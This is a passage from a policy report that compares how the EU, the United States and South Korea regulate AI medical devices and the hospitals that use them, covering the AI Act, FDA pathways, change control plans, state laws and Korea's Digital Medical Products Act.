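Hospitals are "deployers" under the AI Act, meaning organisations that use AI in their work. They will have to follow the maker's instructions and assign trained staff with enough authority to oversee the system. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is suitable for the system's purpose. They must also monitor how the system works, warn the maker about risks and stop using it if it may be dangerous. They must inform affected staff before introducing it.

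These duties would help with the problem of a British hospital replacing its scanners and never checking whether its AI tool still works. An EU hospital would need to consider whether the new images suit the tool. But under the AI Act, hospitals must base their monitoring on the maker's instructions. If the instructions don't include comparing the tool's results with patients' later diagnoses, a hospital could comply and still miss a decline in its performance.

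A weaker duty concerning staff knowledge of AI has applied to hospitals since February 2025, but the EU softened it in 2026. A hospital must now take measures to support AI literacy but does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so a short online course might be enough.

The AI Act gives patients fewer rights than hospitals and manufacturers might expect. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them and the right to an explanation apply only to a separate list of sensitive uses. The list includes AI that triages emergency patients or decides who is eligible for public healthcare, but not medical devices as such. If an AI tool analyses a patient's scan, the patient would therefore have no right under these provisions to be told about it, though data protection law may give them some information.

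### How do the two laws fit together?

In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board, which bring together national authorities, published joint guidance advising that the AI Act and medical device law apply together, and that makers can use one quality system and one set of technical documents for both. They also explained that a product's device class is decided first, and that being high-risk under the AI Act does not raise it.

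The guidance is not binding, but the EU has since written part of the same approach into law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. The notified body will check the AI requirements as part of the assessment that device law requires, so the maker of a stroke tool, for example, does not need a separate certificate for the AI inside it.

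A notified body that already assesses devices can also check the AI requirements if it has met conditions on independence and expertise. It must apply for formal designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties start to apply to devices. If many apply late, there may be too few designated bodies when demand from manufacturers is highest.

The AI Act also allows for planned updates. If a system keeps learning after sale, the maker can describe the expected changes in its original application. Changes within that description do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. This works much like the predetermined change control plans in the UK's draft regulations, although EU device law has its own tests for when a change needs review.

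### When will the high-risk duties apply?

The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, instead of the original date of 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start to the availability of technical standards, with August 2028 as the latest possible date. The final law dropped the link to standards and set the start at August 2028. The European Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July.

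High-risk AI on the separate list, such as emergency triage tools, was due to come under the rules in August 2026 but now has until 2 December 2027. A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall into both groups. In that case, the Omnibus requires the maker to follow the assessment in device law, but it is less clear which group's deadline would apply.

EU legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would oversee them. These are reasonable grounds for waiting. Without agreed standards, for example, a maker can't easily show that it meets a requirement.

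Some products will be exempt from the high-risk requirements even after August 2028. If a maker has sold at least one unit of a model in the EU by then, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A maker that launches a stroke tool in July 2028 could therefore avoid duties that would apply to a rival launching in September. The exemption may not last long for AI products, because companies often want to update them. But it gives companies a reason to hold back major improvements, which could be bad for patients.

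Makers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. Many European hospitals are public, but it is not obvious that each counts as a public authority for this purpose. If they don't, some older tools could stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as hospitals keep using them.

### Could devices leave the AI Act before then?

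A second reform could remove most of these duties before they apply. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed simplifying the device regulations and changing how the AI Act treats medical devices. According to the European Parliament (2025), the purpose is to reduce regulatory burdens on manufacturers.

The proposed change to the AI Act would move the device regulations from Section A to Section B of an annex that lists EU product laws. Section A products must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while most of the Act does not apply to Section B products. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, devices would then have to meet high-risk requirements only if the European Commission later passed an act requiring them to.

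On 26 March 2026 the Parliament voted by a large majority to move devices to Section B as part of the Omnibus, according to Medical Device Network (2026). The Council, where national governments vote, wanted to keep both sets of requirements. Its position prevailed in May, according to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body. The final law moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the law firm Taylor Wessing expected the debate to continue mainly in the revision of the device regulations.

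Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that revision on 3 December 2026. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. Until they do, the August 2028 date remains in force, and companies have to prepare for duties they may never have to meet.

A move to Section B could affect hospitals the most. The European Commission could copy the requirements for makers into device law, as the Omnibus requires it to do for machinery. The list for machinery covers product requirements, quality systems, logs, monitoring by the maker and incident reports, but it leaves out the duties of deployers such as hospitals. If the EU treated devices the same way, makers might keep much the same obligations while hospitals lost theirs, and device law would do little to replace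 them.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) also amend the classification rules. The proposed Rule 11 seems likely to put more software in Class I, where it would no longer need a notified body. That software would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act, as long as devices stay in Section A.

The EU has already begun a middle course that would keep medical devices in the AI Act while dealing with real overlaps between laws. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device law and other product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and limit the duplicated requirements. It can do this for most of the duties on makers but not for the main duties on hospitals, and it can't reduce the overall level of protection. However, makers will have only a year between learning which duties remain and having to meet them.

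### Are the rules too slow and expensive?

There is good evidence that EU device law has been slow and costly. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports in *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that an official evaluation found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The repeated extensions of the transition period are further evidence. Surveys of notified bodies conducted for the European Commission have found that certification commonly takes more than a year, by which time a company's software may be out of date.

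These findings cover all medical devices, from bandages to heart valves, so they do not show how much of the delay comes from AI. They are also stronger evidence about how the system has worked than about whether outside checks are worth having. Patients are harmed when a good product arrives a year late or a bad one arrives on time.

The EU has begun to address the delays without removing the checks. In *MedTech Monthly* (2026), MedTech Europe welcomed a regulation of 4 May 2026 that sets rules for notified bodies' price quotations and timelines and is meant to make assessment more predictable. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that the rules will not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027, and that notified bodies doubt they have the staff to meet them.

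Industry also complains about double regulation. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The maker already has to show that the software is clinically valid and monitor it after sale, so the trade body argues that a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful safety check. It says that moving devices to Section B would keep the same oversight but apply it through device law.

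The first half of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because the AI requirements will be part of the device assessment and not a separate procedure. The maker will still have to produce more evidence, and a notified body will have to examine it. That evidence may add nothing new about accuracy, but a file that shows good average results can contain very little information about which patients were missing from the training data.

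MedTech Europe may be right that oversight of products would be just as strong after the move, but the proposal does not guarantee this, and it would depend on what the European Commission then put into device law. MedTech Europe's argument also leaves out the duties on hospitals.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues more broadly that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed its requirements, with changes "more cosmetic than real". She has a point about the main concession to device makers, an extra year to comply, because if a requirement is excessive, delaying it until 2028 won't make it less so.

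BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, criticised the Omnibus proposal in November 2025 as deregulation that would mainly benefit large technology companies. That criticism was about digital law as a whole and applies less well to medical devices, since many of their makers are small.

The most persistent critic of the device reform is TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations. On the day of the health committee's vote, it warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. In September, its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* had opposed taking devices out of the AI Act, and in July, its *Medizinprodukte* said that the reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. Some of TÜV-Verband's members are paid to assess devices and would lose business if the EU required fewer checks. But the concern about audits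 is serious for AI, because its performance can change between scheduled visits.

### Data and compensation

Two other EU laws cover matters that device regulation mostly leaves out. One is the European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025 and will apply in stages. From March 2029, companies and researchers will be able to apply to a national body to use health records for approved purposes, including training and testing AI. They will work in a secure environment and will not be able to take away personal data. People can opt out of this use of their records.

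This could help with a problem in the UK's AI Airlock, where developers lacked data on some groups of patients. A company in Spain might be able to test its tool on records from several countries and discover that it works badly in one of them, though the regulation doesn't require it to check. If the people who opt out differ from those who don't, the data will be less representative than the size of the dataset suggests.

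The regulation also requires makers of electronic record systems to include standard components for exchanging data and recording who has accessed the data. If the maker of a medical device or high-risk AI system claims that it works with these record systems, it must meet the relevant technical requirements. These rules may cover some administrative software that is not a medical device, but they deal with sharing information safely and do not address whether an AI summary is correct.

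The other law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim against the maker of a defective product without proving negligence. The maker can also be responsible for a defect that appears after sale, for example because of an update or a failure to provide a necessary security fix.

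Patients' claims about AI are difficult to prove because the maker has most of the evidence. Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant information. If the maker refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology is so complex that either would be excessively difficult to prove. The patient still has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the maker can try to rebut the presumption.

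This goes further than British product liability law, which may not cover standalone software. It would help a patient harmed by faulty AI when no doctor had been careless. But a wrong answer does not prove that the AI is defective. If a maker honestly says that its tool finds 95 of every 100 cancers, a patient whose cancer it missed may find it hard to argue that the tool was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

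The directive also does little about hospitals. The European Commission had proposed another law to help people bring negligence claims involving AI, including claims against its users, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Those claims still depend on national law. A patient's position may also vary by country for a while if some governments are late in passing the legislation that the product directive requires.

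### Does the EU have anything like staged authorisation?

Germany has had a form of staged access for health apps since 2020. Doctors can prescribe an approved app, and public health insurance pays for it. If a company can't yet prove that its app helps patients, the federal medicines and devices agency, BfArM, can list it provisionally for up to 12 months. The company must present initial evidence and a study plan. BfArM can extend the period by up to another year, but then it must decide whether to list the app permanently.

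Most apps have entered the list this way, and BfArM has removed some whose makers did not show a benefit. The German system sets a deadline, and a maker that misses it loses guaranteed payment. The UK's plan for staged authorisation still has no such deadline.

The German scheme is only partly comparable because an app must already have a CE mark before BfArM lists it, so payment is provisional but permission to sell is not. Germany also began with lower-risk products, mostly apps that patients use themselves, and opened the list to Class IIb only in 2024. A tool that misses strokes would do much more harm during a provisional year than an ineffective insomnia app, which wastes money and perhaps some months of a patient's time. Insurers have complained about paying for apps before anyone has shown that they work, and the NHS would face the same problem if it bought products with provisional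 authorisation.

The EU as a whole has put more emphasis on testing before sale. Every member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2027, alone or with other countries. The EU has also extended the AI Act's scheme for real-world testing to medical devices. A company will be able to test a high-risk device with a hospital before putting it on the market, subject to safeguards and the separate rules on clinical studies. This lets the company gather evidence from real use, but the device remains a test product throughout, whereas the UK's proposal would give it limited permission for use in ordinary care.

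### The EU on the three tests

The EU has binding rules. Regulators can already enforce the device regulations, and the AI Act provides for fines. However, the dates vary widely and some duties are not yet in force, so a list of laws makes the EU look further ahead than it is.

| Applies from | Rule |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2021 | Medical Device Regulation, including Rule 11 |
| 26 May 2022 | Sister regulation for diagnostics |
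| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot |
| 9 December 2026 | Revised Product Liability Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for devices that need a notified body |
| From March 2029 | Main rules on the use of health data for research and AI |

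The EU's rules cover the life of an AI medical device well but have gaps elsewhere. Device law covers design, sale, updates and incidents, and the AI Act will add duties for hospitals. But an AI scribe that only transcribes may fall outside both device law and the AI Act's high-risk list. A general-purpose chatbot has to tell people that it is AI, and the company behind its model has duties of its own, but none of these rules require its health advice to be correct. Patients have no general right to know when a device uses AI. The EU's framework would therefore also fail a strict definition of "comprehensive", and the part most relevant to hospitals is delayed and at risk of repeal.

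The EU was earlier than the UK, whether we compare laws in force or plans. Rule 11 has applied since 2021, while Britain has yet to change its own classes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before the UK accepted the 44 recommendations. The Commission's *AI Act* page calls the Act the "first-ever legal framework on AI".

The EU's device regulations and Health Data Space are health laws. The AI Act was not written for healthcare, as a defender of the UK's claim could point out, but a general law gives patients the same protection as a specialised one if it covers the same product. A single British framework designed around hospitals might still be easier to follow than several overlapping EU laws.

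## How does the United States regulate AI in healthcare?

The United States already has a law on updating AI devices, while the UK is still drafting a similar one. Since December 2022, the US law has let makers agree future changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices, instead of applying again for each change. Otherwise the FDA treats AI devices much like any others. It has little authority over how hospitals and insurers use AI. Other federal bodies and the 50 states regulate that use, to very different degrees.

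### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). Most AI devices so far have been in Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. An independent body would assess such a device in the EU and Great Britain, but in the US the FDA decides, using one of three main routes.

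| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | Entries on the FDA's AI list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly Class II, with a similar device already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one | 1,553 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | The device is reasonably safe and effective under controls the FDA sets | 40 |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 21 |

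Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, worked out this split from the FDA's public list. The list had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

The number of AI products on sale could be higher or lower than the number on the FDA's list. The FDA finds AI devices by searching public summaries for AI terms, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. The list can also include one product several times. Laurent cites a study in which 1,016 authorisations between 1995 and 2024 covered only 736 devices. Britain still has no such register, even an incomplete one, though the Regulatory Horizons Council asked for one.

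To use the 510(k) route, the maker of a new stroke tool picks an older tool legally on sale, called the predicate. It must show that the two have the same intended use and that any technical differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. This saves each company from proving again that software can usefully look for strokes. But small differences can add up. If tool B misses slightly more strokes than tool A, and tool C slightly more than tool B, B and C may each be close enough to their predicates even though C is clearly worse than A.

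The predicate doesn't have to use AI. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues studied 168 devices from 2024 and found that more than a third of the devices' predicates did not use machine learning (*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 2025).

A product without a suitable predicate can use the De Novo route. In April 2018 the FDA used this route to authorise IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Once a De Novo device is authorised, competitors can use it as a predicate, so the first company does most of the regulatory work. Almarie and colleagues found that the median De Novo review took 372 days in 2024, compared with 151 for a 510(k).

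Premarket approval requires much more, including clinical studies and data on complications. An outside panel also reviews the first device of each kind. Very few AI products have gone through this process.

### How does a maker agree changes in advance?

An American maker that significantly changes its device normally has to apply to the FDA again. In 2019 the FDA suggested that makers of AI devices could instead submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. Congress put this into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

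Under this section of the U.S. Code, a maker doesn't need a new application for any change that is consistent with its plan. But the device must be safe and effective even if the maker never changes it, so a company can't get a weak product cleared by promising to improve it later. The FDA can also set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to notify people if the device stops working as intended.

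Competitors can't use a version changed under a plan as their predicate. If a stroke tool has had three such updates, a rival must compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed. Others can rely on a later version only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application. This stops the FDA from clearing new products by comparison with software it has never examined.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, describes the three parts a plan should contain.

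| Part of the plan | What it covers | Hypothetical example for a skin cancer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should achieve | Retrain the model on more images of dark skin |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release the new version | Release it only if it finds at least 95% of cancers in a separate set of images |
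| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will control the risks | Accuracy on light skin might fall, so test each group separately |

The guidance covers updates that engineers make by hand and those that software makes automatically as it learns. It says test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different hospitals. The labelling should tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

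The guidance isn't binding, so a company may write its plan differently. But if the company departs from the plan after the FDA has authorised it, the device will generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", which are terms in American law for products that are illegal to sell. The FDA can then seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale.

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, for example, updated it under a plan that was part of the original De Novo authorisation. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the old one. The maker used each patient's data in no more than one stage of training and testing, and checked that the update was not worse for particular groups.

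Few companies use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone (16.7%). Both counts can be right only if 2023 and 2025 together produced just 15 plans. That seems unlikely, so the two studies probably counted plans differently.

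Dabek and colleagues concluded that there were "unidentified barriers". One may be that a typical 510(k) review takes only about five months, so writing a detailed plan is a lot of work to avoid a fairly short wait. A company also can't describe how it will use a type of model that hasn't been invented yet. The UK's version of these plans could have the same problems.

### How good is the evidence behind cleared devices?

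Several studies have examined what the public can learn about AI devices that the FDA has authorised. One, reported by RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, covered all 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. For almost a quarter of them, the maker had done no performance study, according to the public documents.

Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 summaries from 2024 gave both sensitivity (the share of sick patients a tool catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). A hospital needs both, because a tool that raised an alarm for everyone would catch every stroke but clear no healthy patients. Only 26 summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. Hospitals deciding what to buy see only what is in the summaries, though the FDA may have seen more.

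Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and medical journals for evidence on the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025. Of these, 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Only three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

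The other 1,354 devices may still be useful. Software that sharpens scans may not need a trial that measures deaths, and a search can miss trials that don't name the product. The finding is more worrying for tools that change who gets treated, because a tool can find more cancers without saving any lives if the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

Recalls are evidence of problems after sale. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (about 6%) had a total of 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that better testing before sale might have caught some of these faults. However, a recall can be a quick software fix, and makers that look harder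 for errors will have more to report.

The FDA said the AI-enabled medical devices on its list had met its requirements, including a focused review of safety and effectiveness and of whether the studies included a suitable range of patients. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* reported the statement when the list had 950 entries. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the devices skipped a legal step, but it doesn't answer the criticism that the 510(k) route requires too little evidence.

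### Does anyone measure performance in use?

All makers must report serious adverse events to the FDA, but US law doesn't generally require them to report regularly on how accurate an AI device remains. The FDA can set performance requirements in a change control plan, though most devices don't have one. If the Commission's proposal for regular performance reports became law, the UK would therefore require more than the US does.

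American officials know about this gap. In 2024 Congress's auditor recommended that the FDA identify the legal powers it lacked. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress then ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some think the FDA's existing powers are enough, and the agency has considered exempting several kinds of AI radiology device from 510(k) review.

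In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle. The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of guidance it will finish if it has the resources. The UK plans to consult on similar questions in 2027, so neither country has settled them.

### Which software does the FDA not review?

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including software for running a hospital, electronic patient records and apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle without mentioning disease.

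The most important exclusion for AI covers some clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. For example, the exclusion could cover a program that reads a patient's record, suggests suitable antibiotics and cites the guideline behind each suggestion. It doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as chest X-rays, or chatbots that advise patients.

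It seems reasonable to check software less if a doctor can see the reasons for its output and disagree, though a busy doctor may not have time to read them.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA said it would ease enforcement for some programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). It also said it would not focus on wellness products that measure things like blood pressure or blood glucose. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to make claims only about general wellness, not specific diseases. As in Britain, a company's claims about a product can determine how much scrutiny the product gets, even if people with heart disease also buy it.

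Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that neither document mentions AI, and that the FDA unusually made the changes without asking for public comment. On the same day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026).

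Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that these are not wholesale revisions. That is true of the law, which only Congress can change, but if the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements against a product, its maker can in practice sell it without review. A later commissioner could reverse that choice just as quickly, which makes it an unreliable basis for companies' plans and patients' protection.

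### What has the FDA done about generative AI?

The FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. It had given "breakthrough" status to at least two such devices. One is RecovryAI's application for patients. The other is Aidoc's First Read, which drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

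Breakthrough status gives a company more help from the FDA and a faster review, but not permission to sell. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA can also speed up the approval of a high-risk device by using data the maker collects after sale. This is a little like the UK's idea of staged authorisation, but the device must still get full approval before ordinary patients use it.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI. Michelle Tarver, who runs its devices centre, said the resulting approach could be "a potential model for regulators around the world" (FDA, 2026). Britain's announcement seven weeks later had much the same ambition, and neither regulator had yet written the rules it was describing.

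The FDA's discussion paper suggests judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A chatbot that explains a leaflet would score low on both scales, while an AI agent that orders drugs by itself would score high. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that makers would first test a device against benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. The amount of monitoring after sale would depend on the risk.

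This could work better than asking whether a chatbot is equivalent to an older device. A good benchmark score may still be a poor guide to how a chatbot will handle an unusual patient, which is presumably why the FDA also wants clinical confirmation. None of this is policy yet, and the paper says it does not propose any changes.

More than 500 comments arrived, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber, which represents businesses including device makers, supported the two scales but warned that badly designed rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices. They argue that makers are best placed to evaluate these tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

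The providers are right about what happens inside the model, which few hospitals could investigate. But a maker can't easily see that a hospital has changed its scanners or that doctors have stopped reading the drafts. The UK Commission's idea of sharing responsibility deals with this better, at least in theory.

### What must hospitals and record companies do?

The FDA regulates products but mostly does not regulate the practice of medicine. Two other sets of federal rules, both from the US health department, affect how hospitals use AI.

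Since January 2025, companies that sell certified electronic health record systems have had to give users information about any predictive AI they supply as part of those systems, including what data the developer used to train it and how the developer tested it for fairness. Most American hospitals use certified systems, so the rule has covered many tools that the FDA never reviews. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals may not have this information in future.

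The other rule is about discrimination. Since May 2025, hospitals and other providers that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce any risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the same regulation that concern gender identity, but not this duty. The duty applies whether or not the tool is a medical device, so it includes software that UK device law would not cover. But because it concerns only discrimination, a tool that works equally badly for everyone would not break it.

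### What do the states add?

Some states have gone further than the federal government, especially on AI that insurers use. American insurers often decide whether to pay for a treatment before a patient gets it, so an automated refusal can have the same effect as a doctor's refusal to treat them. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision that a treatment is not medically necessary. Insurers can use AI to help, but the software can't deny care by itself.

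Several states also require disclosure. In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a qualified professional has reviewed the message. Texas requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, but in an emergency they can do so afterwards, as soon as reasonably possible. This exception would suit an unconscious stroke patient better than a consent requirement, and it shows that a general right to know need not slow urgent care.

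Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists can still use AI for administrative work and some other support, but companies that offer therapy through chatbots can be fined up to $10,000 for each violation. The ban protects people from bad advice, but it also applies to chatbots that would have helped people who can't afford a therapist.

In Utah, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit since 5 October 2026. The company says this is a first for the US, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The state already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

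The acne pilot works much like staged authorisation. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that go on the skin, so most mistakes should do limited harm. Still, a serious harm that affects one in 1,000 patients would probably not show up in the first 500.

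Utah began this pilot one day before the UK government agreed to explore staged authorisation. It covers one condition, and Utah can relax its own prescribing rules but not federal device law. Even so, patients can already use the pilot, while the UK has not yet decided how its scheme would work.

Patients' rights vary by state, which leaves many Americans with little protection. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order can't repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage other states from passing their own.

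### The US on the three tests

The US has binding rules for AI devices, and section 515C was written for products that change. Much of the detail is in guidance, though, and the January 2026 changes show how far the FDA can shift its approach without a new law. The American system is therefore more binding than the UK's accepted recommendations, but less settled than one might expect from the number of documents.

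US regulation of AI in healthcare is not comprehensive. Federal law covers a device from its first application through its updates, but it doesn't require anyone to check regularly that the device still works as well as it did. Hospitals must look for discrimination but have no general duty to monitor accuracy. Whether patients must be told about AI, or protected from an insurer's algorithm, depends on where they live.

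The US clearly acted before the UK on changes to devices. The FDA published a proposal in 2019, and the US law is almost four years older than the UK government's acceptance of the same idea. Dozens of AI devices already have an FDA-authorised plan for changes. The two countries are at a similar stage on performance monitoring and generative AI, with official papers but few rules.

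## Had other countries already made such rules?

South Korea has had a law specifically for digital medical products, including AI devices, since January 2025. It took effect eight months before the MHRA set up the Commission and 20 months before the UK government accepted the 44 recommendations. Japan, China, Singapore, Canada and Australia had also made some of the changes the UK is planning. Most of their binding rules apply to products, and hospitals mostly get non-binding guidance.

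### South Korea's law on digital medical products

South Korea's regulator, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS), approved its first AI device in 2017, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*. It used a law designed around hardware, much as Britain still does. The Digital Medical Products Act, which became law in January 2024 and took effect a year later, gave these products their own rules.

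South Korea's Digital Medical Products Act covers digital medical devices, such as AI that reads scans, and medicines combined with digital technology, such as a drug that comes with an app to check whether patients take it. It also covers "health support devices", such as wearables and health apps that don't treat anyone directly. Parts of the Act did not take effect until 24 January 2026 (Baade and Noh, 2025, *South Korea's Digital Medical Products Act Now Enforced*).

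UK law has no equivalent of Korea's category of health support devices. A British wellness app is either a medical device or outside device law, which is why Numan's weight-loss product was so hard to classify during the AI Airlock. Korea's category is a middle option, with procedures for notifying the MFDS of a product and certifying its performance. But the category's boundaries are still unclear, according to *The Enactment and Implementation of Korea's Digital Medical Products Act* (Chung, Shin and Shin, 2026).

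Korea had already tried something like the "function-based approach" that the UK Commission wants the MHRA to consider. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2020 Korea's regulator, the MFDS, approved Samsung's blood pressure app as a medical device without treating the whole mobile platform as one.

The Act deals with several problems that the UK plans to consult on or is still legislating for:

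| Subject | What Korea changed |
|---|---|
| Risk classes | The MFDS classifies each product individually, not by category, and can assign a temporary class |
| Updates | A maker can submit a change management plan with its application |
| Evidence | The MFDS can use data from ordinary care when it decides on approvals and changes |
| Information | Makers must disclose the training data behind AI products |
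| Security | Makers must protect devices from hacking throughout their life |

South Korea's rules on device changes used to cover any change after sale but now cover only major ones, according to *Regulatory Update on Medical Devices in the Republic of Korea*, a presentation by MFDS official Kwon (2025). Makers that want to update an AI device under a change management plan submit the plan along with other documents, according to Emergo by UL, a consultancy. The UK's draft regulations would introduce similar plans, but probably not before June 2027.

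Korea has done less about monitoring accuracy. The Act allows makers and the MFDS to evaluate products in real use, but Chung and colleagues found no detailed guidelines on how to collect or analyse the data. If the UK required regular performance reports, it could go further than Korea on this point.

The Act exempts certain low-risk studies, including some that use existing data, from the usual approval for clinical trials. The law review article *디지털의료제품법의 의미와 법정책적 과제* warns that looser trial rules could conflict with safety, and that the MFDS would need to supervise products actively to prevent this.

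These rules are binding. The list of articles published by the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (2024) includes powers to inspect companies and suspend their business, as well as criminal penalties and administrative fines.

Korea also had to fill in many details after the Act started. The MFDS issued binding notices on classification and approval in April 2025, then published one new guideline and revised five others in May, according to Shin & Kim's *식약처, 디지털의료기기 관련 가이드라인 6종 제개정* (2025). In July, Chung and colleagues interviewed three experts, who complained of unclear criteria and feared that different authorities would interpret the law differently. Three people can't represent an industry, and the MFDS has since addressed some of their criticism. It published detailed guidelines on classification in November, according to MLex's *South Korea issues more guidelines on AI-applied medical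 products* (2025). On 27 July 2026 it clarified when a maker needs clinical trial data, according to Jung's *MFDS streamlines digital medical device approvals* (2026). Korea was therefore already revising its rules while the UK Commission was finishing its report.

### What did Korea say about generative AI?

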